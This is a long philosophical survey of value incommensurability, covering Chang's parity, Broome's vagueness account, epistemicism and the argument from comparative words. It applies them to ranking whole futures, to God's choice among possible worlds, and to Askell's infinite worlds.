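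Suppose that B is better all the same. Reason then settles the choice at the bottom of the series but not the choice between A and B, and Boot says that for Raz this may be the change from comparable to incomparable. Boot takes the small-improvement argument to support Raz. His objections do not show that A and B are incomparable, as he acknowledges, but they give a believer in incomparability a consistent account of where comparability might stop. Someone can accept that a large gain in one respect outweighs a small loss in another without accepting that every gain can be weighed against every loss.

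Elson objects to the form of the argument. By the same form of reasoning, someone with a million pounds is not rich, because someone with £1 is not rich and one extra pound never makes a person rich. Philosophers call this kind of fallacy a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap, because the original version removed grains from a heap one at a time. Each step seems harmless because "rich" has no sharp boundary. If "comparable with Mozart" has no sharp boundary either, each step from Talentlessi to Michelangelo will also seem harmless, but the conclusion may still be false.

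Chang anticipated this problem in her thesis, where she answered that such a fallacy can arise only if a predicate applies in degrees, and that comparability does not come in degrees. In her 2002 article she argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of any of the standard relations. Elson replies that this rules out only one kind of vagueness. Michelangelo might be definitely incomparable with Mozart, and Talentlessi definitely comparable with Mozart, while some middling sculptors are borderline cases. This can happen even if comparability does not come in degrees, because a sculptor can be worse than Mozart by a lot or by a little, and as the gap narrows it may become unclear whether he is worse at all.

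If the border is sharp instead, the argument avoids the fallacy, but it doesn't need a chain. A sharp border means that one small step turns a comparable sculptor into an incomparable one, which Chang's principle denies. Anyone who accepts the principle has already rejected the sharp border, so the series of sculptors adds nothing. Elson does not claim to have refuted parity. We know that the conclusion about the rich man is false, so a step in that argument must be wrong, but nobody can simply point out that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

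Andersson (2016) raises a related objection in *Parity and Comparability*, that the principle may beg the question and leaves very little room for incomparability. Almost any good can be made worse in small steps until something else is clearly better. If the principle holds, the two original goods were already comparable. Chang had considered in her thesis whether her argument proved too much. She replied that it does not by itself show that everything is comparable, since one must still show that a suitable series exists for each pair. But she believes that such series can be found and that nothing is incomparable.

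This reply explains why she is comfortable with the result, but it gives Raz no reason to accept the principle. The principle rests mainly on the feeling that such a small change could not matter so much, and Elson's blurred border would produce the same feeling even if the principle were false. The Chaining Argument therefore makes parity look possible but gives a committed opponent little reason to believe in it. Chang expects the most persuasive arguments to be those that show what parity can explain and other relations cannot.

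### Choosing between things on a par

Chang uses parity mainly to explain choice. She holds that a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. Since options on a par are comparable, she can say that either choice in a hard case can be justified. She later argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that such choices are hard because of parity, rather than ignorance or incomparability.

Parity also differs from equality in what it permits over a series of choices. Suppose someone chooses a musical career over a better-paid version of a legal career. Later she is offered the original, lower-paid legal career and switches to it. Each choice seemed permissible, but she ends up with a worse legal career than the one she turned down. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang distinguishes three senses of "rationally permissible" and argues that parity has a practical role that neither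 the standard relations nor incomparability can fill. Someone may choose either of two equally good options whatever she has chosen before, but when options are on a par, what she may choose depends on her earlier choices.

Boot answers that a follower of Raz can say the same, because incomparable options create the same trap and call for the same care. Chang concedes that the trap arises in both cases but attributes it to different causes. With parity, she says, there is a rational answer, which is that either option is permissible, while with incomparability there is no answer. Boot sees little difference in practice, since the person cannot work out by reason which career to choose in either case.

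Chang's more distinctive proposal is that people can then give themselves a reason. Rational people are usually thought to discover reasons and respond to them. Chang (2021), in *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, argues that creating reasons is also a central part of rationality. As *An internalist approach to hard choices* (2024) describes her theory, people can do this only when the reasons that the world supplies have "run out", meaning that they fail to settle the choice. For example, a clarinettist for whom music and law are on a par might commit herself to music rather than tossing a coin, and her commitment would give her a further reason to be a musician. If a law firm then raised its offer slightly, she would have more reason to stay in music, although someone without her commitment could reasonably take the job.

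The proposal fits the way people talk about marriages and vocations, where commitment seems to matter. But it is puzzling how willing something to be a reason could make it one, and Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, agrees that such powers seem mysterious. She argues that we cannot adequately explain them by social practices, human interests or values. Others try to do without them. The 2024 paper traces hard choices to desires that have several dimensions, which a person may permissibly combine in more than one way. The person resolves the choice by adjusting how strong the desires are, so the will does not have to create a new reason.

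According to Boot, Chang's proposal adds nothing to what Raz had already said about the will. This seems hasty, because for Raz the will selects one of the eligible options, while for Chang it adds to the reasons for an option. But the will's ability to create reasons may not depend on parity. A follower of Raz could hold that committing to one of two incomparable careers gives someone a reason to stay with it. Chang would need to show that commitment can create reasons only where the options are comparable.

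### If M and S are on a par

Suppose that M, with its small societies on Earth, and S, with its vast civilization in space, are incommensurable. Raz would call them incomparable, but Chang could argue that they are on a par. Suppose S loses one discovery or library at a time until it is clearly worse than M, and therefore comparable with it. If no small loss can turn comparability into incomparability, M was also comparable with the original S.

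Even if M and S are on a par, both are better than R, the future of war and misery, so choosing R over either of them for its value would be a mistake. So would choosing M when one could have M+ without giving anything up. But M+ could still be on a par with S, in which case one more song cycle would not oblige anyone to prefer the small societies.

A single person choosing between M and S could commit herself to one of them, as the clarinettist does, but it is less clear that a whole society could. Boot points out that individuals can treat an open choice as a way of shaping who they are, but a group can do this only if its members share a will, and usually they don't. The people deciding between M and S would probably include admirers of both. If they chose M, the admirers of S could regret the discoveries that nobody would now make, but they would have no ground for saying that the others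 had chosen wrongly, and nor would the admirers of M if S were chosen.

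## The views that a ranking exists, whether vague, hidden or complete

Raz and Chang agree that none of the standard relations holds between the legal and the musical career. Many philosophers think that one of them does hold, and that we misunderstand our hesitation. Some say that "better than" is vague, so it is indeterminate which relation holds. Others say there is an exact answer that we cannot know. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue from the way we use comparative words that some standard relation must hold, whether or not we can tell which. These views can be combined, and Dorr and colleagues regard hard comparisons as borderline cases.

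### Borderline cases of "better"

The moral philosopher John Broome defends the vagueness view in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). He begins by comparing a reddish orange with a series of colours that runs from pure red to bluish purple. The reds at one end are definitely redder than the orange, and the purples at the other end definitely are not. Some colours in between are neither definitely redder nor definitely not redder. This gives no reason to posit a new relation between colours, because "redder than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does.

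A common account of vagueness, which Kit Fine developed in 1975, uses sharpenings, the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. On one sharpening, "bald" might apply to everyone with fewer than 10,000 hairs, and on another to everyone with fewer than 12,000. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate. A man with 11,000 hairs is a borderline case, but it is definitely true that he is either bald or not bald, because he is one or the other on every sharpening.

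Suppose the original legal career scores 50 and the better-paid one 51. Sharpenings of "better career" weigh beauty and money differently, so they give the musical career different scores, from 40 to 60. Music is worse than both legal careers if it scores 45, better than both if it scores 55, and between the two if it scores 50.5. On every sharpening, music is better than, worse than or equal to each legal career, so it is definitely true that one of these relations holds, but it is indeterminate which.

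This explains what is wrong with the small-improvement argument. On any sharpening where neither original career is better, music scores exactly 50, so the better-paid legal career is better than music. No sharpening therefore makes all the premises true. They seem true because it is easy to mistake "not definitely better" for "definitely not better". Gustafsson (2013) also argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate, though he thinks Espinoza's earlier version of the objection is unsuccessful.

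The scores don't prove that the hesitation is due to vagueness. Someone who believes in incommensurability could use the same scores and say that one career is better only if it scores higher on every acceptable weighting. It would then be false, not indeterminate, that either original career is better.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elson and Andersson appeal to simplicity to decide between these readings. Everyone should accept that "better" is vague, since if we raise a musician's pay a penny at a time, no particular penny seems to make that career clearly better than law. If vagueness is enough to make us hesitate in the way we do, we don't also need incommensurability or a fourth relation such as parity. Their opponents then have to find something about hard comparisons that vagueness can't explain.

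Chang, in her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, thinks hard comparisons differ from vagueness in what stipulation can settle. If it is indeterminate whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can settle the question by stipulating that he is. But if we stipulated that investment banking is a better career than interior design, the question of how the two compare would remain open. She calls this "resolutional remainder". It arises even when little is at stake. A teacher who arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's has not settled which is more beautiful.

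Dorr and colleagues reply with a series of careers, each slightly better than the last, that starts with one that is not good and ends with one that is. It is surely vague where the good careers begin. Yet disagreements about where to draw that line seem just as substantive as disagreements about law and music, and an arbitrary stipulation would settle them no better. So the feature that Chang points to may belong to value words in general. She answers a similar proposal by saying that its defenders must explain why vagueness about value behaves so differently from vagueness about baldness. That demand is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the hard cases are something other than vagueness.

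### The collapsing principle

The argument from economy shows at most that we don't need incommensurability. In 1997 Broome tried to show that there can't be any.

Take a series like Chang's, but keep the legal career fixed and raise the musician's salary until music goes from definitely worse than law to definitely better. Suppose some of the careers in the middle are incommensurable with law. For these, it is definitely false that either career is better and definitely false that they are equally good. Since "better" is vague, there should be a borderline zone rather than a sharp line between these careers and the ones definitely better than law. In that zone, law is definitely not better than music, but it is indeterminate whether music is better than law.

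Broome found this combination suspicious. In the borderline zone, the musical career has an advantage, since we can rule out that law is better but cannot rule out that music is. He thought that such an advantage was enough to make the musical career better. The collapsing principle states this for any comparative, and for "better" it says:

If X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X.

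The principle implies that any musical career in the borderline zone is definitely better than law. But then it isn't a borderline case, so the zone cannot exist. Without the zone, a single penny would have to turn a career that is definitely not better than law into one that definitely is. Broome thought it more plausible that no careers in the middle are incommensurable with law. If so, all the hard cases are borderline in both directions, since it is indeterminate whether music is better and whether law is.

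Elson found a counterexample to the principle, which Broome's 2022 chapter accepts. Elson prefers to spend his holidays in large countries, but he doesn't care how large they are, and among countries that are not large he doesn't care about size at all. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. We can work out how the three compare as holiday destinations for him:

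1. Ireland is definitely not better than France. On sharpenings where France is large, France is better, and on the others the two are equally good.
2. It is not definite that France is not better than Ireland, because on some sharpenings France is large.
3. By the collapsing principle, France is definitely better than Ireland.
4. France is better than Ireland only on sharpenings where France is large. So France must be large on every sharpening, which makes it definitely large.

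This contradicts the assumption that France is a borderline case. The same reasoning about France and China shows that China is definitely better than France, so France is definitely not large. The principle is false because it implies that France is both definitely large and definitely not large.

Broome answers that the example is highly contrived and that he knows of no more natural property that behaves this way. The example also contains no incommensurable countries, since any country that is definitely neither better nor worse than France is definitely equally good.

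But Dorr and colleagues have a counterexample to Broome's collapsing principle that uses an ordinary comparative, "heavier than". A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is now indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. So the statue would have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which is clearly wrong. Broome might reply that "the statue" is vague here, not "heavier than", and restrict his principle to vagueness in the comparative itself. Elson's example would still be a problem for the restricted principle.

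Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, pointed out that a weaker principle survives Elson's example and still excludes incommensurability. Its conclusion is only that Y is definitely either better than X or equally good, which is true of France and Ireland. Broome does not adopt the weaker principle, because he sees nothing attractive about it once the stronger one is rejected. He still thinks that the original principle may hold in common cases and provides some evidence for vagueness. But a believer in incommensurability can say that Elson's example removed the reason for accepting either principle.

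### Broome's restatement

Broome's 2022 chapter relies more on gradation. As the musician's salary rises through the range of hard cases, the musical career seems to come gradually closer to being better than the legal one. The vagueness view can explain this, because a small raise keeps the musical career better than law on every sharpening where it already was, and makes it better on some others too. If the musical careers in this range were incommensurable with law, they would all be definitely not better and definitely not worse, however much they differed in pay. Broome concedes that a theory of incommensurability could add gradation by other means, so this evidence is inconclusive.

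Broome also uses gradation to explain what goes wrong in a series of choices like that of the clarinettist, who ended up with a worse legal career than the one she had turned down. In his example, Sartre's pupil is offered a fairly safe passage to Britain and chooses to stay with his mother. The next day only a more dangerous passage is available, and he takes it. If going and staying were incommensurable on both days, each choice would be definitely permissible. Broome examines three ways believers in incommensurability might explain what the pupil did wrong, and finds none satisfactory.

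If the comparisons are vague, the pupil's mistake is easy to explain. On any sharpening of "better", either the safe passage is better than staying or staying is at least as good. If the safe passage is better, he was wrong to stay on the first day. If staying is at least as good, it is better than the dangerous passage, so he was wrong to leave on the second day. It is therefore definitely true that he did something wrong, although it may be indeterminate which choice was wrong. Broome doesn't conclude that someone who has stayed once must stay for good. If the safe passage was nearly definitely better than staying, the pupil may come to regret his first choice, and it seems reasonable for him to reverse it, even at some loss.

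Chang objects that the pupil need not have made any mistake. She calls the loss in such a sequence "normative leakage" and thinks it is permissible precisely when we face hard choices. To show this, she imagines "Easy World", where everyone can always see which career, home or spouse is best, or that two are equally good. People there would only have to discover what reason requires and comply with it. In our world, she argues, people can determine the direction of their own lives, which includes changing their minds even when they lose something by it. The pupil's case therefore supports vagueness only if we already think he went wrong. Many people would say that someone who trains as a lawyer, leaves for music and returns to a worse legal job has been unlucky or indecisive, but not that one of those choices must have been a mistake.

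### An exact answer that nobody can know

According to epistemicism, another theory of vagueness, vague words have sharp boundaries, but we cannot know where they are. Some exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, and we call a man a borderline case because we can't tell which side he is on. If "better career" also has sharp boundaries, it is either true or false that the legal career is better than the musical one. At least one judgment in the small-improvement argument is then false, but we can't say which.

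The epistemicist explanation improves on the idea that people cannot notice small differences in value, which had trouble with raises of $20,000. An epistemicist can say that we don't know the correct exchange rate between salary and artistic satisfaction. That ignorance doesn't matter when we compare two legal careers that differ only in salary, since the higher salary is better at any rate. It matters a great deal when we compare law with music, because even a large raise might not settle the comparison at every rate that, for all we know, could be correct. Hidden boundaries would also explain why it is often hard to say whether a comparison is hard. There is no clear line between the raises that leave us hesitating and those that settle the matter, and an epistemicist can put this down to the same kind of ignorance.

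Sharp boundaries do not imply a complete ranking, though. It could be plainly false that law is better than music, plainly false that music is better, and plainly false that they are equal. Epistemicism would then imply only a sharp line between the careers that are better than law and those that are incommensurable with it. Ruling out incommensurable careers requires another premise. According to Dorr and colleagues, Flanigan and Halstead (2018) proposed a principle that links "good" to "better". Roughly, anything good is better than anything that is not good. Flanigan and Halstead argue from this principle and epistemicism that options must be comparable.

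A ranking could also be hidden for reasons other than vagueness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Forrester (2022) suggests that options may appear incommensurable only because of limits on what we can know. With more knowledge we might be able to rank them, even on a cardinal scale, but that knowledge may be difficult or impossible to acquire. Someone could in principle reduce this kind of ignorance by learning more about the two careers or about what makes a life good, whereas an epistemicist's boundaries would remain unknowable even to someone who had learned all of that.

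The usual objection to both versions is that nothing seems to make one exchange rate correct. Our words and actions don't single out a precise rate between money and music, and it is hard to see what else would. Dorr and colleagues answer that one correct rate is no harder to believe in than a single cent that separates the good careers from the rest, which anyone who accepts sharp boundaries already has to believe in. Epistemicists can therefore dismiss the objection fairly easily, but it still gives others a reason not to become epistemicists.

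### The argument from comparative words

Dorr and colleagues defend a principle they call Comparability, which covers every comparative expression in ordinary language. For any quality F, if two things can be assessed for F at all, then one is at least as F as the other. A thing can be assessed for F if it is at least as F as itself, so the principle leaves out noncomparable items, such as the number five and the sky when compared for blueness. Careers can be assessed for goodness, so the principle implies that of any two careers, one is at least as good as the other.

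They begin with inferences that sound trivially correct. If Taylor's paper is not as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's paper is better. If Alex had no more fun than Sam, then Sam had at least as much fun as Alex. If two papers or two evenings could be incommensurable, these inferences would sometimes lead from a truth to a falsehood. We don't make such inferences with relations that do leave some pairs unranked. For example, nobody concludes from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that the computer is part of the carburettor.

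An opponent could say that we make these inferences only because anyone who compares two papers assumes they are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with a sentence like "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A minus." If the speaker were assuming comparability, the sentence should sound inappropriate when Taylor's paper is better written and Kyle's is more accurate, but it sounds fine.

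Their best evidence comes from a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which is like the one Flanigan and Halstead used. If Kara is healthy and Sam is not, then Kara is healthier than Sam. If one career is good and another is not, the first is better. This seems as obvious as anything we know about the word "good", and it conflicts with the claim that incommensurability is common.

Suppose two clarinet careers differ by $10 a year and some legal career is incommensurable with both. The same reasoning should apply to clarinet careers all the way down the salary scale, with different legal careers. At some point on the scale, a clarinet career is good and the one that pays $10 less is not. If the legal career that is supposedly incommensurable with both is good, it must be better than the lower-paid clarinet career, which is not good. If it isn't good, the higher-paid clarinet career must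 be better than it. Either way, the legal career is comparable with one of them.

Someone who believes that law and music are incommensurable could allow an exception at the point where careers start to be good. But this would be strange, since the considerations on each side are much the same there as elsewhere on the scale. The same argument works for "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best". We can draw many such lines, each needing its own exception, until there might be no room left for incommensurable careers.

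The remaining option is to reject Strong Monotonicity, and *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies by challenging this principle. The principle could fail if, for example, a career counts as good when it is better than a certain middling career. A musical career might be neither better nor worse than the middling one, and so not good. The middling career with $10 more is better than the middling career, and so good. But someone persuaded by the small-improvement argument will say that the extra $10 does not make it better than the musical career. A good career would then not be better than a career that is not good.

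Defenders of incommensurability can therefore reject the principle without contradicting themselves, but they still have to explain why it seems so obvious. They might say that we usually think of clear cases, in which the good career is well above the line and the other well below it. Dorr and colleagues respond that it seems just as obvious that any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't, and that this general claim isn't limited to clear cases. They also point out that philosophers often hedge when they state the judgments behind the small-improvement argument. Parfit says that we "might claim" that neither of two things is better, and Chang supposes that we "rationally judge" it. People talk this way about borderline cases. Someone may say that a man is "not bald, but not not bald", meaning only that he is not definitely either.

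It is less clear what facts about words show about value. Dorr and colleagues allow that people can give a comparative phrase a special meaning that violates Comparability. Logicians, for example, call one claim "at least as strong as" another if the first entails the second, which leaves many pairs of claims unranked. A philosopher could likewise introduce a term for being at least as good on every reasonable way of weighing the considerations. This relation would be incomplete, and English grammar could not show that it matters less to choice than the ordinary meaning of "better". In a companion paper on the controversial consequences of Comparability, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl acknowledge that readers who reject those consequences may treat them as further arguments against the principle. The linguistic evidence makes it harder to assert that neither career is better and that they are not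 equally good, but it does not settle whether reason always favours one of them or is indifferent between them.

### What the three views imply for M and S

If "better" is vague in the way Broome thinks, it is definitely true that M is better than S, worse, or equally good, but it may be indeterminate which. On Raz's view, people who chose M would definitely have made a permissible choice, whereas on Broome's it would be indeterminate whether they had. Improving M would bring it closer to being definitely better than S.

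If there is a hidden ranking, then the admirers of M or the admirers of S are mistaken, and both are if the two futures are equally good. A society that chose M might have made an enormous mistake without any way of finding out. Whether it should investigate first depends on why we are ignorant. A few more centuries of philosophy might help if we understand friendship or discovery poorly, but they wouldn't if we don't know where the boundary of the word "better" lies.

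The linguistic argument implies only that one of the futures is at least as good as the other. It does not establish which is better, or even whether the answer is determinate, and it does not supply a cardinal scale. A sceptic who calls whole histories noncomparable could accept the argument and still refuse to rank M and S.

### One ultimate good or several

Mill's view of pleasure suggested that a monist, who believes there is only one ultimate good, might be unable to rank every pair of futures. The difficulty does not depend on differences in quality.

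A single good can have more than one dimension. Parfit thought that when two painful ordeals differ greatly in both length and intensity, there is no precise truth about whether one is worse, because no scale fixes the relative importance of the two dimensions. The same could be true of pleasure. If people in M feel intense joy for short periods and people in S are mildly content for much longer, a monist about pleasure needs an exchange rate between intensity and duration to compare the two futures. That rate might be vague, hidden or nonexistent. Monists who believe in a complete ranking need a further claim, such as that pleasure comes in units we can add up.

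Pluralists can have a complete ranking if they accept a definite rule for combining their goods. Suppose that friendship and discovery are the only ultimate goods, that each has a numerical measure, and that one unit of friendship is worth exactly three of discovery. Then every future has a total, and any two totals can be compared. A complete ranking is also possible without an exchange rate. James Griffin uses "trumping" for the relation in which any amount of one good, however small, is more valuable than any amount of another. If friendship trumped discovery, we could rank futures by friendship first and use discovery only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. M would be better than S if it contained even slightly more friendship, whatever S's people had discovered. Few pluralists would accept such a rule, but it ranks every pair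 of futures without reducing either good to the other.

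## The small-improvement argument applied to two whole futures

Replace the legal career with M, the million years of small societies on Earth, and the musical career with S, the vast civilization in space. M+ is M with one more great song cycle. The argument then has these premises:

1. M is not better than S, and S is not better than M.
2. M+ is better than M.
3. M+ is not better than S.
4. If M+ is better than M, and M and S are equally good, then M+ is better than S.

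As with the careers, it follows that M and S are incommensurable.

Premise 4 follows from the transitivity of "at least as good as", whatever we are comparing. Premise 2 is less secure, because people would spend time writing and listening to the song cycle that they would otherwise have spent on something else. Kraay (2011), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and God's Choice of a World*, also allows that a property that usually makes a world better may stop doing so past a certain point or in certain combinations. We can avoid both problems by describing the improvement in terms of people. Let M+ contain the same people as M, with some better off because of the music and nobody worse off. M+ is then better than M by the Pareto principle, which Askell (2018) defends in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*.

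Premises 1 and 3 are judgments about entire histories. Anyone who measures a future by its total welfare will reject premise 1, because S contains so many more lives. People hesitate between the two careers whatever their theory of a good career, but those who hesitate between M and S have usually already rejected total welfare as the measure.

The argument also depends more on Premise 1 here than it does with careers. The song cycle only helps to show that M and S are not exactly equal. Someone who believes in a finely graded scale already expects this, because an exact tie between two histories with trillions of lives would be very unlikely. She thinks one future is better and we cannot see which. To answer her, we need a reason to think our hesitation shows that neither is better.

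### Does "a good future" mean one thing?

People have a lot of practice judging careers and roughly agree about what to look for, but nobody has that kind of practice with histories. Kraay takes the value of a world to depend on its good-making and bad-making properties. His traditional examples of good-making properties include the presence of free moral agents, the variety of phenomena and the simplicity of the world's natural laws. A longtermist would probably start with how people's lives go and leave out the simplicity of the laws. Two people with such different lists may mean different things when they ask which future is better.

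One person can do this too. She may think M is the better place to live and S is the greater achievement, and hesitate because she keeps switching between the two standards. We could test for this by asking her only which history an impartial and benevolent observer would want to happen. If she still hesitates, ambiguity was not the whole explanation. Many people probably would still hesitate, since the observer also has to weigh friendship against discovery.

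M is better than R, the future of war and misery, on almost anyone's list. But "better" can be clear in some cases and vague in others. Kraay borrows Chang's example of two philosophers, Eunice and Janice, each of whom surpasses the other in some qualities of philosophical talent. If no way of weighing the qualities is the right one, we might conclude that neither philosopher is more talented. Broome would say instead that it is indeterminate who is more talented. With futures, people disagree even about which qualities belong on the list. The less settled the list, the more likely it is that premises 1 and 3 are indeterminate rather than true, which favours Broome's view over those of Raz and Chang.

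### Histories too long to survey

M and S are exact histories, but nobody can hold an exact history in mind. Spending one second on each of M's roughly hundred trillion lives would take more than three million years. In practice we judge M from its short description, and we may be right to hesitate over that description even if a complete ranking of exact histories exists.

A believer in incommensurability can reply that the argument needs only one pair of exact histories. She will say that a series of versions of M running from clearly worse than S to clearly better, like Chang's series of salaries, should include some that no further information would rank against S. But we could examine a middling legal career in detail, whereas we only infer that the middling versions of a history exist.

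Another reply compares two histories that are almost the same. The philosopher William Mann (1991) imagined a woman, Teresa, who must choose between serving the dying poor in Calcutta and a successful career in opera. Mann thought that neither life was better and that they were not equally good, since it would be absurd if one more outstanding performance of *Tosca* made the operatic career the better life. Kraay suggests that two worlds that differ only in which career Teresa has may be incommensurable too. Everyone else's life is the same in both worlds, so we don't need to know anything about those lives. This conclusion is much narrower, though, because M and S differ in nearly every life they contain, and whether incommensurability between single lives carries over to them depends on how the differences add up.

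### Improvements too small to feel

Suppose M+ adds a thousand good lives to M instead of a song cycle. This is a huge gain by ordinary standards, but it increases M's population by only one part in a hundred billion. The same fraction of an eighty-year life is about a fortieth of a second.

We can infer that M+ is better than M because it contains everything in M and more. But we compare M+ with S only by our general impressions of them, and adding a thousand lives to M doesn't change our impression of it. If M and S were exactly equal, premise 3 would be false, yet we would be just as inclined to accept it. Our inclination to accept the premise is therefore no evidence for it.

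People are insensitive to size even when the numbers are far smaller. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. What people will pay is not the same as what they think is better, but it would be surprising if their impressions of whole civilizations were more sensitive to numbers than their impressions of birds.

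Making the improvement larger helps only if people can grasp the difference. If we add ten trillion lives to M, its population grows by a tenth, but we still picture the same small societies. Ten more healthy years for everyone would change what we picture, because a typical life would be different. If someone still denies that M+ is better than S, she isn't simply overlooking the improvement. Some admirers of S would deny it, since longer lives on Earth do nothing to replace the lost discoveries. Others who had hesitated between M and S would prefer M+ once the improvement was this large.

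### Berlin on cultures and the perfect society

Isaiah Berlin argued, without relying on the small-improvement argument, that whole ways of life have no common scale. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he described an old assumption in Western thought that every genuine question has one true answer and that all the true answers fit together. If that were true, we could in principle describe a perfect society and rank real ones by how close they came to it.

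Berlin credited two eighteenth-century thinkers with undermining this picture. The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico held that only a harsh society, ruled by ambitious and cruel warriors, could have produced Homer's epics, though a gentler age has its own achievements. The German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder held that each culture has its own centre of gravity, and that we misunderstand a culture if we judge it by how far it anticipated ours. Berlin concluded that some great goods exclude others, so a perfect society that combines them all is incoherent, not merely unattainable, and that we cannot rank such cultures on a single scale.

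Even if no society can have every good, there might still be a best society. Nobody can spend the same evening both at the opera and at home with friends, but one of the two may still be better. So Berlin needs some other reason to deny that there is a common scale.

Herder's point about judging cultures by their own standards might provide one, but it may prove too much, because a cruel culture could then be excellent by its own standards. Berlin rejected this relativism. He thought that we can understand remote cultures because human beings have much in common, and that understanding them leaves us free to condemn them. But then there is some shared standpoint from which one culture can be worse than another, and Berlin has to explain why we can't rank two good cultures from it. It isn't enough to say that their goods are unlike, since we can rank a romance above a dessert even though their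 goods are unlike too. He could appeal to small improvements, but he would then face the same doubts about our impressions of large wholes.

A whole future can also contain goods that no single society could combine. Homer's Greece and gentler ages that read Homer belong to the same history. Some people could keep the small societies of M on Earth while others settled space and built the civilization in S, and this mixed future might well be better than either M or S. Berlin's exclusions apply to a whole future only when two goods cannot exist even in different places or at different times. A culture that depends on being the only one in the universe would exclude other cultures in this way, but friendship and scientific discovery don't exclude each other.

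### Worlds that God might have created

Philosophers of religion have long debated how whole worlds compare, because many theists believe God chose this world from all the possible ones for its value. Leibniz thought God must have chosen the best world, since otherwise God would have had no sufficient reason for the choice. Kraay argues that some worlds cannot be ranked against others and that this makes it hard to see how God could have chosen rationally.

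The first part of Kraay's argument makes more precise the idea that each culture has its own standard. Descartes seems to have held that God's will determines what is good. If so, God could have made different properties good, and the standard for evaluating a world would vary from world to world. Kraay calls all the worlds that share a standard a "cluster", and argues that worlds from different clusters cannot be compared. Ranking the standards themselves would require a higher standard. But anyone who thinks the ordinary standards could have been different should think the same about the higher one, and would then need a third to judge it by.

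Kraay's clusters require a difference in what is good, not merely in what people believe is good. So even if M's people will care about friendship and S's people about discoveries, that alone doesn't justify judging M by how much friendship it contains and S by its discoveries. M and S continue the same past, so the same standard applies to both unless things become good because later generations value them.

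Kraay also argues that worlds can be unranked even if a single standard applies to all of them, because there may be several legitimate ways to weigh a world's qualities and because a small improvement may not settle a comparison. He then divides a cluster into hierarchies. Worlds in the same hierarchy can be compared with each other, but not with worlds in any other hierarchy. Suppose that two hierarchies each have a best world. Bruce Langtry (2008) argued that God would act better by creating a world that is unsurpassed in its hierarchy than by creating one that is surpassed. This rules out the lesser worlds in each hierarchy, but gives God no reason to choose one of the two best worlds over the other. Kraay shares Chang's comparativism, the view that a rational choice must rest on how the options compare. It follows that God's choice between them would be irrational, and Kraay thinks this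 threatens the belief that God is perfect.

*Incommensurability, incomparability, and rational world-choice* (2014) argues the opposite, that God could rationally choose one world even if some worlds were not comparable. Myron Penner, commenting on a draft of Kraay's paper, had argued that choosing between incomparable worlds is not irrational if the choice is unavoidable. Kraay replies that this assumes a perfectly rational chooser of worlds is possible, which is the point in question. Raz, who thinks people can choose rationally between incomparable careers, would probably side with Penner.

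An earlier step in Kraay's argument, the claim that some worlds are unranked, is more useful for comparing M and S. Since God knows every detail of every world, imagining God's choice seems to remove the worry about histories too long to survey. But we are the ones imagining that God would find no ranking, and we have only short descriptions to go by. A theist who accepts comparativism and is sure that God chose rationally could instead conclude that there must have been a ranking. A similar line of thought made Leibniz confident that there is a best world.

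Kraay also considers that one world might be better than all the others even though some of the others are unranked. For example, a Ford Focus and a Chevy Aveo might be incomparable, while a Toyota Matrix is better than both. He leaves it to others to show that this could be true of worlds. The future with M's societies on Earth and S's civilization in space is at least plausibly better than two futures that we cannot rank against each other.

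### Unranked infinite worlds

Askell compares worlds that contain infinitely many people, a possibility she takes seriously because some successful cosmological theories imply it. In her examples, people's happiness is the only good that differs between worlds, so her argument doesn't depend on comparing different kinds of goods. It also doesn't depend on hesitation about hard cases.

One world, Clement, has an endless series of islands, each with three happy people and one unhappy person. Another, Stormy, has one happy person and three unhappy people on each island, and nobody lives in both worlds. Most people would say at first that Clement is better. Simply counting the people at each level does not support them, because both worlds have infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Askell argues that neither world is at least as good as the other. Besides the Pareto principle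 and transitivity, she relies on two assumptions:

- If two pairs of worlds are alike in everything except which particular people play which roles, "at least as good as" holds in one pair exactly when it holds in the other.
- For any pair of worlds, there is another pair just like it in which the people have exchanged roles.

She divides Clement's people into three infinite groups. Group A is happy, and groups B and C are unhappy. In Stormy, groups D and E are happy and group F is unhappy. She then exchanges the two populations. Duplicate Clement is exactly like Clement, but Stormy's people live in it, and Duplicate Stormy is exactly like Stormy, but Clement's people live in it. The exchange puts each group at these levels, with a dash where a group does not exist:

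| World | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clement | happy | unhappy | unhappy | – | – | – |
| Stormy | – | – | – | happy | happy | unhappy |
| Duplicate Clement | – | – | – | happy | unhappy | unhappy |
| Duplicate Stormy | happy | happy | unhappy | – | – | – |

Suppose Clement is at least as good as Stormy. Then Duplicate Clement is at least as good as Duplicate Stormy, because the second pair differs from the first only in who plays which role. But Stormy is better than Duplicate Clement by the Pareto principle, since group E is better off and nobody is worse off. Duplicate Stormy is likewise better than Clement, since group B is better off and nobody is worse off. By transitivity, Clement would then be better than itself, which is impossible. So Clement is not at least as good as Stormy. Askell divides the people differently to show that Stormy is not at least as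 good as Clement either.

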